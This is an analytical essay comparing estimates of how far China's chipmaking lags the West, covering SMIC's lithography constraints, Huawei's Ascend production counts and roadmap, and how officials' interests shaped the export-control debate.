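SMIC is about five years behind TSMC in making the most advanced logic chips in high volume, according to *How Innovative Is China in Semiconductors?* (2024), a report by the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank. The report is based on studies of several Chinese chip companies, interviews with specialists, and data on patents and scientific articles. These methods don't directly measure a lag in years, so the figure probably reflects the specialists' judgement.

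Product dates support an estimate of about five years. TSMC was mass-producing 7 nm chips in 2018, and Huawei launched its phone with SMIC's 7 nm processor in August 2023. Tom's Hardware's *Intel CEO Gelsinger says China is ten years behind in chipmaking capabilities* put the lag at about five and a half years. Dan Hutcheson of the research firm TechInsights, whom ITIF quotes, measured the lag in generations and said that Chinese companies were two behind, as they had been five and ten years earlier. If he is right, the controls did not widen the manufacturing gap, although they may have stopped China from narrowing it.

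The estimates vary with the technology being compared. In announcing its report, ITIF (2024) put China two to five years behind in most areas and about two years behind in designing logic chips. Dylan Patel and his fellow analyst Doug O'Loughlin thought Huawei's phone processor was at worst 18 months behind its competitors. They were judging the finished product, including its graphics and network speeds, and good design can make up for some of the disadvantages of an older process. The investor Nori Chiou put Chinese companies a decade behind in high-bandwidth memory. All these figures except the two-year estimate for design appear in the ITIF report itself.

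### Ten years, or ten to fifteen

At Davos on 17 January 2024, Klaus Schwab asked Pat Gelsinger, then Intel's chief executive, when China would catch up with the frontier of chip technology. Gelsinger replied that there was "a ten year gap" and that the export policies made it "sustainable", according to the transcript from the World Economic Forum (2024). The ten years is how far behind China is, rather than how long it would take to catch up. A sustainable gap means that China does not catch up while the policies last.

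Gelsinger gave two reasons. The first was that American, Dutch and Japanese controls had limited China to 10 to 7 nm processes, while Intel and its rivals were racing to get below 2 nm and then to 1.5 nm. The second was that a leading factory needs German mirrors, Dutch machines and Japanese chemicals, among other things, and China would have to replace them all.

ITIF thought the real gap was "probably half that", which is consistent with the dates for chips already in production. Gelsinger's number works better as a forecast, since he was comparing China's existing process with processes that Intel had not yet brought into production. A foundry stuck at 7 nm, TSMC's level in 2018, would be ten years behind in 2028, and the gap would keep growing unless China started improving as fast as the leaders.

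Christophe Fouquet, who became ASML's chief executive in 2024, has given the most widely repeated estimate. In July 2024 he told the German newspaper Handelsblatt that China was a decade behind the United States in chip technology (Lim, 2024, *China is still a decade behind the U.S. in chip technology*). That December he told the Dutch newspaper NRC that because of the ban on EUV exports "China will lag 10 to 15 years behind the West".

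Reporters have read that sentence in different ways. Tom's Hardware's *ASML CEO says China is 10 to 15 years behind* treated the figure as SMIC and Huawei's current lag behind Intel, TSMC and Samsung. TrendForce's *U.S. EUV Export Ban Causes China's Chip-Making to Lag* (2024) treated all of it as a delay caused by the ban. Fouquet's wording suggests the second reading. But the ban could have caused all 10 to 15 years only if China would have been level with the West without it, and Hutcheson's account puts Chinese companies two generations behind well before the ban.

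Fouquet repeated the same range in November 2026 on the podcast *Future Proof*. 凤凰网's *中国距离EUV光刻机还有多远* (2026), an article on the Chinese portal Phoenix, reports the range as a lag in its text but as 10 to 15 more years of catching up in its headline. If Fouquet meant a catch-up time in 2024, the estimate should have fallen by about two years by then. If he meant a lag, it should have risen, because he also said the gap was widening. Either change could be too small to show in a range five years wide.

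The range may come from the age of the equipment. Fouquet said in May 2026 that the DUV machines ASML sells to China use technology from 2015, "eight generations of chip technology ago", according to Global Times' *ASML CEO says tighter curbs to push China toward creating competing tools* (2026), which relayed a Reuters interview. That technology was then 11 years old, which is within his range, but a machine's age is a poor guide to the chips a factory can make with it.

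### How old machines print fine patterns

The finest pattern that a lithography machine can print in one exposure depends mainly on its light. Engineers measure the pattern by its half-pitch:

smallest half-pitch = k × λ / NA

Here λ is the wavelength and NA, the numerical aperture, describes how wide a cone of light the optics can gather. The factor k depends on the manufacturing process and cannot fall below 0.25 in a single exposure. The best DUV machines use 193 nm light and reach an NA of 1.35 by putting water between the lens and the wafer, a technique called immersion. Standard EUV machines use 13.5 nm light and have an NA of 0.33.

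DUV: 0.25 × 193 / 1.35 ≈ 36 nm

EUV: 0.25 × 13.5 / 0.33 ≈ 10 nm

Node names don't give the actual size of a chip's features. The tightest lines on a 7 nm chip have a half-pitch of roughly 15 to 20 nm, which is too fine for a single DUV exposure, so a factory without EUV needs multipatterning. One multipatterning method avoids some of the repeated exposures. The factory prints a line, coats both sides with a thin film and etches the original line away, which leaves two thinner lines. Doing this twice turns each line into four, which in theory lowers the DUV limit from 36 nm to 9 nm, slightly finer than a single EUV exposure can print.

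TSMC also made its first 7 nm chips with DUV machines, since chips made with EUV did not reach the market until 2019. SMIC could therefore match what TSMC had sold in 2018 by using imported DUV machines skillfully, without a Chinese EUV machine. This is the main reason a country can be decades behind in lithography machines but only five years behind in chips.

Extra exposures slow production and can ruin more chips. Suppose a foundry replaces one EUV exposure with four DUV exposures on each of ten layers. Each DUV machine can then process only a quarter as many wafers for those layers. If each of the 30 extra exposures ruins 1% of the chips, only 74% survive (0.99³⁰), before counting other defects. The film method needs fewer exposures but more equipment for depositing and etching thin layers, and Allen had named a shortage of that equipment as SMIC's problem.

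Analysts disagree about how much this has held SMIC back. ITIF describes the process as slow, expensive and difficult to run at volume. Patel called it a "real, high volume production process technology" with strong yields. Allen later put the share of AI chips that worked at only 20%, which suggests that Patel was too optimistic, at least about large dies.

Huawei has tried to make more advanced chips with the same machines. In March 2024 it announced patent filings for quadruple patterning, a few months after SiCarrier, a state-backed Chinese company, received a related patent aimed at some of the dimensions of 5 nm chips. Patel expected a true 5 nm chip from Huawei and SMIC in 2025 or 2026. TSMC began mass-producing 5 nm chips in 2020, so Huawei and SMIC would still be five or six years behind.

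### Decades without foreign machines

SMIC's five-year lag depends on equipment that China cannot yet make, and the estimates of "decades" assume that China loses access to it. Those estimates date from early February 2023, just after the United States agreed with the Netherlands and Japan to restrict more chipmaking tools. Liu's South China Morning Post article, *Why Chinese AI and semiconductors could fall decades behind*, reported that industry insiders thought the tighter sanctions could leave China decades behind in both chips and AI. The most specific estimate was that China might need at least 20 years to regain lost ground without foreign technology.

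Leslie Wu, a Taiwanese consultant and an executive at Jinhong Gas, told the newspaper that the deal had "officially shut" the door to non-American equipment. The 20-year estimate is a catch-up time, but regaining lost ground could mean returning to an earlier position rather than matching the leaders. The estimate also depends on a condition that was never met, because ASML kept selling older DUV machines to China, which provided a third of its sales in 2025, according to Global Times. SMIC's progress since 2023 therefore neither confirms nor refutes the estimate.

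China's own lithography machines are a better test, and they make a lag of one or two decades plausible. Shanghai Micro Electronics Equipment, China's leading lithography company, claimed in December 2023 to have developed a machine for 28 nm chips. TSMC was making such chips by 2011, with foreign machines. *China's first home-grown immersion DUV production reveals real test beyond prototypes* (Li, 2026) reported in July 2026 that China had begun producing its own immersion DUV machines for limited commercial use. ASML's first immersion machines date from the mid-2000s, about 20 years earlier.

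Even these machines may not be fully Chinese. Huawei is funding Chinese lithography suppliers and pushing SMIC to use their tools, but the flagship machine contains lenses from the German company Zeiss (Stanciuc, 2026, *China's answer to ASML runs on German lenses*, drawing on the Financial Times). Zeiss sells those lenses only to ASML. Without more of them, the supplier may be able to build a few machines but not as many as SMIC would need.

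### The EUV prototype and its target dates

The Shenzhen prototype produces extreme ultraviolet light but had not made a working chip by December 2025. Reuters reported that former ASML engineers had built it by reverse-engineering ASML's machines, using parts from second-hand equipment. It fills almost an entire factory floor. After failing to match the size of ASML's machine, the builders made theirs many times larger to increase its power.

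The main weakness of China's EUV project is the optics. An EUV machine fires lasers at droplets of molten tin 50,000 times a second, turning them into hot plasma, and mirrors focus the light the plasma gives off. Zeiss takes months to make these mirrors, and the Chinese researchers have struggled to obtain anything comparable. Jeff Koch, an analyst at SemiAnalysis and a former ASML engineer, told Reuters that he had no doubt the project was technically feasible and that only the timeline was uncertain. China can also work from an existing commercial product, an advantage ASML never had.

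In October 2026 the Chinese start-up Langdao Silex showed a standalone EUV light source that produced just over 15 watts. ASML's first machines for volume production needed about 250 watts to expose wafers fast enough. Langdao Silex expects to commercialise its source in another three to five years, according to Tom's Hardware's *China startup demoes prototype EUV light source*. That would be between 2029 and 2031, and a light source is only one part of a lithography machine. Richard Yu, who heads Huawei's consumer business, confirmed the same month that Chinese EUV machines were in development but gave no timetable, according to WinFuture's *Huawei bestätigt die Entwicklung chinesischer EUV-Lithografie* (2026).

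A genuine ASML EUV machine in China would shorten all these timelines. In June 2026 the US government suspected that one could be operating there, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told ASML's executives so. ASML denied it, according to *ASML denies US accusation an advanced machine reached China* (Gore-Langton, 2026). ASML then gave the Americans a list of its machines, which showed 314 EUV machines in operation worldwide and 26 retired, with none in mainland China (凤凰网, *ASML CEO富凯*, 2026).

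Reuters contrasted the prototype's realistic target of 2030 with the decade analysts thought China would need to match the West on chips. But to match the West, China would need dozens or hundreds of reliable machines in addition to a working prototype. ASML expects to deliver about 65 more of its own in 2026 alone.

The industry's estimates can be compared more fairly by the year in which China would start mass-producing 3 nm chips under each one. TSMC and Samsung started in 2022, so the last column of the table adds each lag to that year, assuming the lag stays constant.

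| Estimate | Object | What the years count | Chinese 3 nm mass production |
|---|---|---|---|
| ITIF, 2024: about 5 years | Leading logic chips in high volume | Lag | 2027 |
| Gelsinger, 2024: 10 years | Chipmaking under the export controls | Lag | 2032 |
| Fouquet, 2024 and 2026: 10 to 15 years | Chipmaking without EUV | Lag, though some reports read it as a delay or a catch-up time | 2032 to 2037 |
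| Insiders, 2023: at least 20 years | The whole industry without foreign technology | Time to regain lost ground | No date follows, because the foreign supply continued |

The five-year lag will probably grow. TSMC uses EUV for its 3 nm chips, and the Shenzhen prototype will probably not make a working chip before 2030, so SMIC would have to use DUV alone to reach 3 nm in 2027. If SMIC gets to 5 nm and stays there until 2030, it will be ten years behind TSMC by then. Ten years was too long an estimate for 2024, but it is a reasonable forecast for the end of the decade.

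### Whether the speakers' interests bias the numbers

ASML has the most obvious stake. IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026) reports that the MATCH Act, a bill before the US Congress, would bar ASML from selling or servicing chipmaking machines in China and put up to $9 billion of its sales at risk. Fouquet argues that selling China equipment more than ten years behind the frontier preserves the West's lead. The case for new rules is weaker if that lead already looks large under the present ones. A distant Chinese rival also reassures ASML's shareholders. Both are reasons for him to give a high figure, but he also warns that a total ban would speed up Chinese toolmaking, which gives him a reason to play up China's abilities.

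The dates of actual machines provide a check on Fouquet's estimate of 10 to 15 years. ASML had an EUV prototype 24 years before China did, and immersion machines about 20 years before. The estimate is if anything too low for lithography, but it was two to three times too high for chips on sale in 2024. Any bias probably comes from applying a number that suits lithography machines to chipmaking as a whole.

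Gelsinger's interests were more mixed. In the same Davos interview, he called for a second round of American chip subsidies, which politicians are more likely to fund if China seems close behind. Intel also wanted to keep selling to China, which Gelsinger had visited in April 2023, as Fortune (2023) reported. Further restrictions on that trade look unnecessary if the lead over China is long and secure, so his ten-year estimate suited Intel's sales there better than its request for subsidies.

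Some of the lower estimates come from people with a reason to stress China's progress. ITIF wants a more active American industrial policy and warns that belief in an automatic American lead encourages a "lackadaisical attitude". Patel called the export controls "lackluster" and Huawei's processor "scary". But customers could buy that processor in 2023 and TechInsights could take it apart, so accepting the five-year figure requires much less trust in its source.

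## Two official estimates of June 2025: two years behind in design, 200,000 chips in output

In June 2025, David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, said China was at most two years behind in chip design. The Commerce Department estimated that month that Huawei could make no more than 200,000 AI chips in 2025. Huawei looks like a closer rival by the first estimate than by the second, but the two are compatible because a company can design good chips and still make very few of them.

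### A generation, or about two years

Sacks told Bloomberg Television that China had become adept at evading export controls and was at most two years behind the United States in design, The Japan Times reported. In an interview on 20 June, he said that Nvidia was "something like one-and-a-half or two years ahead" of Huawei, according to Fox Business' *Trump's top tech expert warns US can't get complacent in AI competition* (2025).

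Tom's Hardware's *White House crypto and AI adviser warns China catching up* quotes Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, as saying, "Our technology is a generation ahead of theirs." A generation of Nvidia's chips lasts roughly two years, so Huang's estimate is about the same as Sacks's. In 2024, ITIF had also put China about two years behind in designing logic chips.

Neither man explained which chips he was comparing. The likeliest pair is Huawei's best chip at the time, the Ascend 910C, and Nvidia's B200, a Blackwell chip. The research organisation RAND estimated that a Chinese company might need 300,000 910Cs to match 100,000 B200s, in RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025). That is a threefold gap per chip. The 16-bit speed of Nvidia's fastest chips has grown by 68.7% a year, so the gap converts to:

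ln 3 / ln 1.687 ≈ 2.1 years

This is almost exactly Sacks's upper figure. Comparing the 910C with the H100 gives about the same gap. The 910C has about 80% of the H100's processing power on paper, and RAND describes the H100 as a chip from 2023, two years before Sacks spoke.

Other reasonable comparisons give a longer lag. The H100 began shipping in 2022, and the 910C still fell short of it in 2025, so matching chips by date puts Huawei about three years behind. By December 2025, after Nvidia had released the B300, McGuire estimated that the best American chips were about five times as powerful as Huawei's best. At the same growth rate, a fivefold gap equals a lag of 3.1 years.

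RAND estimated that the chips Huawei was building were about four years behind the American state of the art, twice Sacks's figure. Its estimate covered both the 910C and the older 910B. The 910B has one large die and the 910C has two, so a 910B should have about half the 910C's processing power, or about 40% of an H100's. That is not much more than the A100 of 2020, which had about a third of an H100's.

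### What the 910C can and cannot prove

Comparisons of chip specifications also overstate how well Huawei's chips perform. DeepSeek, a leading Chinese AI laboratory, reportedly found that the 910C delivered about 60% of an H100's performance in inference (running a finished model). CSIS's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race* adds that DeepSeek found Huawei's chips unattractive for training new models. The 60% figure is therefore for the easier task, although McGuire cites it as evidence about training.

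A chip with 80% of the H100's power on paper but 60% in use loses a quarter of its advantage over older chips. If Nvidia's B200 has no comparable loss, RAND's threefold gap becomes fourfold and the lag rises from 2.1 to 2.7 years. McGuire's fivefold gap becomes almost sevenfold, which implies a lag of 3.6 years. Date matching still gives a lag of about three years, because even at 60% the 910C falls between the A100 and the H100.

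Sacks's estimate was at the low end of a range of two to four years, with most comparisons near three. It holds up if one compares specifications and uses the B200 as the American chip.

The 910C is also better evidence of Huawei's design ability than of China's manufacturing ability. Epoch AI cites a teardown that found logic dies from TSMC and memory from Samsung and SK Hynix in the chip. Sacks was talking about design, so he could fairly count a chip with foreign parts, but "two years behind" would have misled readers who took it as an estimate of what China could produce by itself.

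The two dies in Huawei's 910C each measure about 665 square millimetres. Huawei reduced the die size to about 400 for its next chip, the Ascend 950, which depends much more on SMIC. Epoch AI thinks the likely reason was to get more working dies from each wafer. McGuire points out that the 950 has less total processing power than the 910C, and he thinks this could mean that most or even all of the earlier dies came from Taiwan.

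### Who said 200,000

Some accounts credit the Commerce Department's production estimate to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, and others to Jeffrey Kessler, who had succeeded Estevez as head of BIS. According to the hearing records, Lutnick gave the number first and Kessler made it official.

On 4 June 2025, Senator Chris Coons asked Lutnick how many advanced chips China would make that year. Lutnick replied that the Chinese "say they're making them" but were not, because the United States had restricted the tools. When Coons mentioned a Financial Times report of fewer than 400,000 chips, Lutnick said, "I think probably closer to 200,000," according to the transcript in Rev's *Lutnick Testifies on Budget Request*. He gave no source. A minute earlier, he had used the same number for the wafers he said the United States was making, each of which yields many chips.

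Kessler testified eight days later at a House hearing on his bureau's budget (U.S. House of Representatives, *Bureau of Industry and Security Fiscal Year 2026 Budget*, 2025). According to Zafar's *China's Huawei Can Make 200,000 Advanced AI Chips In 2025 At Most*, Representative Bill Huizenga asked him whether Lutnick's number was the government's formal estimate and whether it covered all Chinese AI chips or only Huawei's. Kessler answered that Huawei's capacity to make Ascend chips that year would be "at or below 200,000", as quoted in *Huawei's Advanced AI Chip Capacity Assessed at Only 200,000/Year*. He expected most or all of the chips to go to companies in China.

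Kessler had given an upper limit on Huawei's capacity, but others soon repeated it as a forecast of output. *US Says Export Controls to Keep Huawei AI Output Limited in 2025* (Bloomberg Law, 2025) reported that Huawei would be able to make "just 200,000" chips, and a congressional letter in July said "about 200,000". McGuire later wrote that the department expected China, rather than Huawei, to make that many.

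Neither official explained the calculation, but CSIS's figures for SMIC suggest one. About 80 of Huawei's dies fit on a wafer, and roughly 16 of them work fully. Each 910C needs two, and about 75% of the chips survive packaging:

16 / 2 × 0.75 = 6 finished chips per wafer

At that rate, making 200,000 chips a year would take about 33,000 wafers, or 2,800 a month. That is 14% of the 20,000 wafers a month that CSIS gives as SMIC's 7 nm production. That share is plausible, given how many wafers Huawei's phones needed. The Commerce Department's estimate therefore makes sense if it covered only chips with dies made in China, but it is much too low if it also covered chips that Huawei could assemble from dies it already owned.

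### Nearly three million dies from Taiwan

Huawei had a large stock of such dies. The United States had cut it off from TSMC in 2020, but Huawei ordered through other companies, and TSMC made the dies and shipped them to China. CSIS reported early in 2025, citing government officials, that Huawei had more than 2 million. RAND put the number at about 3 million that spring, and the research firm SemiAnalysis put it at more than 2.9 million in September. In January 2025, BIS tried to stop such indirect orders with a rule that allows foundries to make advanced chips only for approved designers.

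RAND estimated that the 3 million dies equal about 1 million H100s in computing power. The dies would make 1.5 million 910Cs, which equal 1.2 million H100s if each 910C delivers the 80% of an H100's performance it has on paper, or 0.9 million at DeepSeek's figure of 60%. RAND's estimate falls between the two but seems to leave out packaging losses. If a quarter of the chips fail during packaging, the total drops to between 0.7 and 0.9 million H100s.

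Even CSIS's lower count, two million dies, was hard to reconcile with the official estimate of 200,000 chips. Two million dies are enough for a million 910Cs, of which about 750,000 would work after packaging. Huawei had not necessarily planned to use all the dies in one year. But CSIS had published its figure, which came from government sources, before Lutnick and Kessler testified. Either the department left these dies out on purpose, or it assumed that something else would limit Huawei's production.

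### Dies are not finished chips

Press reports citing people familiar with Huawei's plans put its 2025 output at 300,000 to 400,000 chips. In September, SemiAnalysis estimated in *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025) that Huawei shipped 507,000 Ascends in 2024 and would ship 805,000 in 2025, including 653,000 910Cs. It called the reported figure of 200,000 "significantly off the mark".

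They counted dies and memory separately to see which would run out first. They expected SMIC to make enough dies in 2025 for a million 910Cs and almost half a million 910Bs. Huawei also had a stock of dies from TSMC, but it did not have enough high-bandwidth memory (HBM) to use all its dies, so many would not become finished chips that year.

Patel and colleagues estimate that Samsung had supplied 11.4 million of China's 13 million stacks of high-bandwidth memory, including 7 million in the month between the announcement and enforcement of the December 2024 controls. Each 910C uses eight stacks, so the stockpile was enough for about 1.6 million chips.

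This total seems too large for memory to have been the limit in 2025, because SemiAnalysis's figures for 2024 and 2025 add up to only 1.3 million chips. Packaging failures may explain the difference. If a quarter of the packages fail and their memory is lost with them, 1.3 million finished chips use up the memory for 1.75 million. Epoch AI later concluded that some of the memory stock lasted into 2026, so the shortage was probably less severe than SemiAnalysis thought, or Huawei was rationing its supply.

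SMIC's contribution is even less certain. At CSIS's yield, the dies that SemiAnalysis expected from SMIC would have taken about 13,000 wafers a month, almost two-thirds of the 7 nm production that CSIS described. Patel and colleagues put SMIC's capacity much higher, at 45,000 wafers a month at 7 nm and below by the end of 2025. McGuire says SMIC may have supplied few or none of Huawei's dies.

SemiAnalysis estimates that Huawei's output in 2024 and 2025 contained about 2 million dies. Packaging losses would raise the number used to about 2.6 million. TSMC's 2.9 million dies would have been enough for Huawei, in principle, to build all of those chips without SMIC, so the number of finished chips can't show how much SMIC contributed.

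### How the forecasts compare with the later estimate

McGuire's December 2025 analysis used two scenarios because the estimates varied so widely. The middle one assumed that Huawei would make 400,000 910Cs in 2025, the top of the range in press reports. The high one doubled that to 800,000, which McGuire considered very aggressive. He also cited a SemiAnalysis estimate of 200,000 to 300,000 finished chips for 2025, but that does not match SemiAnalysis's September article. The article estimates that Huawei could make 250,000 to 300,000 910Cs in 2026 using only Chinese HBM, so McGuire may have used a figure for the wrong year.

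In September 2026, Epoch AI estimated 800,000 Ascends for 2025, the same as McGuire's high scenario. This is the best available estimate of the outcome. SemiAnalysis's estimate agrees with it, but that is weaker confirmation because both use the same figure of 13 million stacks for the memory stockpile.

| Estimate | What it counts | Chips in 2025 | Compared with Epoch AI's 800,000 | Share of Nvidia's 2025 compute |
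|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lutnick, 4 June 2025 | Advanced chips made in China | About 200,000 | A quarter | About 1% |
| Kessler, 12 June 2025 | Huawei's capacity for Ascends | 200,000 or fewer | A quarter or less | About 1% or less |
| Press reports, 2025 | Huawei's plans | 300,000 to 400,000 | Three-eighths to a half | About 2% to 2.5% |
| Patel and colleagues, September 2025 | Finished Ascends, whatever the origin of the dies | 805,000 | Almost equal | About 5% |
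| McGuire, December 2025, middle scenario | 910Cs | 400,000 | A half | Under 3% |
| McGuire, December 2025, high scenario | 910Cs | 800,000 | Equal | About 5% |
| Epoch AI, September 2026 | Finished Ascends | 800,000 | (later estimate) | About 5% |

The shares for McGuire's scenarios are his own. The others are his high-scenario share scaled by the number of chips, which slightly overstates SemiAnalysis's share because some of the Ascends in its estimate are the weaker 910B.

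### Four times too low, and still a small share

If Epoch AI is right, Huawei made at least four times as many chips as Kessler said it could. Even so, his broader point that Huawei's output was very small next to Nvidia's would still hold.

Nvidia sold about 4.5 million AI chips in 2025. Epoch AI's estimate of 800,000 Huawei chips would be 18% of that number, but only about 5% of the computing power, because the average Nvidia chip was between three and four times as powerful. The Commerce Department's estimate of 200,000 chips would be a little over 1% of Nvidia's computing power. If McGuire's 5% figure is right, Huawei would have needed about 16 million 910Cs to match Nvidia.

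Adding other companies lowers the Chinese share in the high scenario only slightly, from 5% to about 4%. McGuire estimates that Cambricon, another Chinese designer, would add 12% to Huawei's computing power if it made the 300,000 chips it hoped to sell in 2026. Google's own AI chips would add 34% to Nvidia's.

McGuire expected Huawei's computing power to shrink relative to Nvidia's even if Huawei's production grew quickly. In his high scenario, Huawei makes 2 million chips in 2026 and 4 million in 2027, but its computing power drops to 4% of Nvidia's and then 2%. In his middle scenario, the figure is 1% in 2027. He assumed that Nvidia would make 50% more chips each year and move most of its production to more powerful models. He calculated that even a hundredfold increase in Huawei's production by 2027 would leave it with less than half of Nvidia's output. Epoch AI's estimate for 2026, just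 under 4%, is so far close to his high scenario.

The error barely affects the claim that Huawei makes a tiny fraction of Nvidia's compute, but it changes the estimated lag by more than a year. The Commerce Department's count implies that Nvidia produced about 80 times as much computing power as Huawei, while Epoch AI's count implies about 20 times. Nvidia's output has grown about 2.8-fold a year, so these ratios correspond to lags of 4.3 and 2.9 years.

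The extra chips depended on dies from Taiwan and memory from South Korea, much of which Huawei had obtained before the rules took effect or by evading them. The department may therefore have been roughly right about Chinese manufacturing but wrong about the size of Huawei's foreign stockpile. If so, Huawei exceeded the estimate in 2025 mainly because the rules came too late and were not fully enforced, and it could not do so again once the stockpile ran out.

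### What the numbers were for

Both figures became part of a dispute over which American chips to sell, and to whom. Sacks wanted to keep the most advanced chips from China but sell freely to the rest of the world. An American lead of two years or less made that case more urgent. He warned that if the United States restricted sales elsewhere, it might one day find that "Huawei is everywhere". The administration had already dropped a Biden-era rule that would have made it harder to export advanced chips to many countries.

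Kessler's estimate weakens this argument. To take over foreign markets, Huawei would need chips to export, and Kessler expected nearly all of its chips to stay in China. In 2025 the shortage of chips was a much bigger obstacle to Huawei's exports than its two-year lag in design. Sacks could reply that production might grow quickly, and Kessler himself told Congress that China was "catching up quickly".

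Huang also wanted to sell to China, and he warned that if American companies stayed out, "Huawei has got China covered". His description of Nvidia as a generation ahead made its products look superior, and his warning made the ban look pointless. His argument depends on Huawei being able to supply the whole Chinese market, and Huawei's lag in design is not evidence that it can.

Kessler was defending a request to Congress for $303 million for BIS, according to Axios' *BIS head defends budget hike request* (2025). A low production figure suggested that the controls were working, and his warning against complacency explained why they needed more money. On the same day, Lutnick said of China, "We're not going to send them our best stuff," according to Bloomberg Law's *China Having Advanced Chips 'Never on The Table,' Lutnick Says* (2025).

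In July 2025, Nvidia announced that it would apply to resume sales of the H20, a chip designed for the Chinese market. John Moolenaar, chairman of the House Select Committee on the CCP (2025), which investigates competition with the Chinese Communist Party, objected in a letter to Lutnick. He cited the department's own estimate, Kessler's 200,000 chips, as evidence that Chinese companies could not simply replace the H20 with domestic chips.

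The miscount does affect this argument. Nvidia had reportedly shipped a million H20s to China in 2024. Compared with that, 200,000 Ascends look like a poor substitute, but 800,000 look like a fairly good one, at least while the foreign parts lasted. In processing power, even 200,000 would roughly match the million H20s, because a 910C has about five times as much as an H20. But Moolenaar's argument was about memory, which matters most for inference and is a strength of the H20.

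He also proposed that the department stop using American chips as its benchmark and instead set a limit slightly above what China could make. Such a limit would rise with Chinese capability, unlike the fixed one that Estevez had described in 2022. It would also make estimates like Kessler's much more important, because misjudging Chinese chips would directly change what Nvidia could sell.

SemiAnalysis had the highest estimate of Huawei's chip output but still favoured strict controls. Patel and colleagues argued that Huawei's dependence on foreign memory made HBM the most important item to block, and that selling Blackwell chips to China would only help it through the shortage. One could therefore accept a higher estimate of Huawei's output without concluding that the controls had failed.

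On 8 December 2025, the administration announced that it would allow sales of the H200, a much more powerful chip than the H20. McGuire attributed the decision partly to concern that Huawei was becoming a serious competitor, and he used his 800,000-chip scenario to argue that it was not. Moolenaar objected again. In his letter for the House Select Committee on the CCP (Moolenaar, 2025), he pointed to evidence that Huawei's flagship chip came from Taiwan and South Korea, and he called total computing power, rather than the efficiency of each chip, "the engine of progress". Feith (2026) made a similar case for the controls in Senate testimony in June 2026, citing a forecast that Huawei would produce 1% to 2% as much AI computing capacity as the United States that year.

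## Epoch AI's 2026 estimate: three to four years behind until at least 2030

In its September 2026 report, Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's chips will remain three to four years behind Nvidia's until at least 2030. It puts Huawei's 2026 output at less than 4% of Nvidia's, measured in computing power. *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026), a summary of the report, gives a lag of around four years for both chip performance and total output. Unlike the Commerce Department, Epoch AI has published its model of Huawei's production and the inputs, so outsiders can check each step.

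The report attributes much of the gap to export controls but does not model a world without them. Its estimate of three to four years therefore measures how far behind China is, not how much of that lag the controls caused.

### From the Ascend 950 to the Ascend 970

Huawei's flagship for 2026, the Ascend 950, comes in two versions with the same logic dies. The 950PR has slower memory and suits prefill, the stage in which a model reads the user's prompt. The 950DT has faster memory and suits training and decode, the stage in which the model writes its answer. Both are rated at about one petaflop (a thousand trillion operations per second) at 8 bits. That is half the speed of the H100, which is why the estimated lag for 2026 is four years.

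For later years, Epoch AI relied on Huawei's plans. In the Huawei keynote *Groundbreaking SuperPoD Interconnect*, Xu (2025) promised a new chip generation every year, each with twice the computing power of the last. The Ascend 960 would follow in late 2027 and the Ascend 970 in late 2028. Nvidia's B200, which arrived in late 2024, reaches about 5 petaflops. The 970 would be the first Huawei chip to come close, at 4 petaflops, so the lag in 2028 would again be four years.

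Huawei will get little help from denser transistors. SMIC's best process in mass production fits 113 million transistors per square millimetre, about half as many as the TSMC process Nvidia uses for Rubin, its successor to Blackwell. SMIC's next process should increase that density by only about 20%. Huawei therefore needs another 3.3-fold gain from larger dies, more dies per package or better design to make the 970 four times as fast as the 950. Larger dies and packages fail more often, and Nvidia is enlarging its packages too. Xu conceded that mainland China would lag in process nodes "for a relatively long time".

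### Huawei's accelerated roadmap

Huawei changed this plan on 17 September 2026. It will now launch the 960DT in the first quarter of 2027 and the 960PR in the third, according to AsiaOne's *China's Huawei sets 2027 launch for new AI chips* (2026). Peddie (2026) notes in *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again* that the 960DT, the training version, will come three quarters early, but he cautions that a datasheet has yet to confirm some of the numbers. The specifications below for the 960 and later chips come from the Russian trade site ServerNews' *ИИ-ускорители Huawei Ascend 960DT с 288 Гбайт памяти* (2026).

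| Chip | Planned launch | 8-bit speed (petaflops) | 4-bit speed (petaflops) | Memory (GB) | Memory bandwidth (TB/s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 950PR | Early 2026 | 1 | 2 | 128 | 1.6 |
| 950DT | Late 2026 | 1 | 2 | 144 | 4 |
| 960DT | Early 2027 (was late 2027) | 2 | 4 | 288 | 9.6 |
| 960PR | Third quarter of 2027 (was late 2027) | 2 | 8 (was 4) | 192 | 2.4 |
| 970 | 2028 | 3.6 (was 4) | 14 (was 8) | 288 | 14.4 |
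| 980 | 2029 | 7.2 | 28 | 384 | 38.4 |

Most of the improvement is at 4 bits. Shilov (2026), in *Huawei details AI accelerator roadmap, pulls in next-generation Ascend NPUs*, notes that the 960PR's speed at that precision is double what people expected. A week after the announcement, Somala and Bye described the new target as a sevenfold gain over two generations, which is the increase from 2 to 14 petaflops at 4 bits. At 8 bits the gain is only 3.6-fold, slightly less than Huawei promised in 2025.

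The 970's lag now depends on the numerical precision used. At 8 bits it still falls short of the B200, so it would be at least four years behind in late 2028. At 4 bits it would narrowly beat the B300, which first shipped in mid-2025, so it would be about three and a half years behind. Both results fit the original estimate of three to four years, so the faster roadmap does little to change it.

Huawei may not keep to the plan. It launched the 950PR on schedule in March 2026, but the first card to use the chip reaches 1.56 petaflops at 4 bits, according to TrendForce's *Huawei Debuts Atlas 350 on Ascend 950PR with In-house HBM*. The roadmap promised 2 petaflops, so the card falls 22% short. Huawei lists a faster version of the 950PR at about 1.78 petaflops, still 11% short. Shortfalls of this size barely affect the lag, but any delay to the 970 would lengthen it by the same amount.

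### Turning memory wafers into chips

Epoch AI assumes that memory is the constraint on Huawei's production volume. Its calculation starts with the number of wafers that CXMT, China's largest memory manufacturer, uses for HBM. SemiAnalysis puts that number at 5,000 a month at the end of 2025, 30,000 in 2026, 55,000 in 2027 and 100,000 in 2028.

Two assumptions about timing then cut Huawei's 2026 output from Chinese HBM by a factor of four. One is that CXMT reaches SemiAnalysis's figure for each year only at the end of that year, and the other is that five months pass between starting a memory wafer and finishing a chip. At 30,000 wafers a month, CXMT would start 360,000 in a full year. But chips that Huawei finishes in 2026 use memory wafers started between August 2025 and July 2026. If CXMT expands steadily, it starts about 86,000 wafers from January to July 2026, plus at most 25,000 in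 the last five months of 2025.

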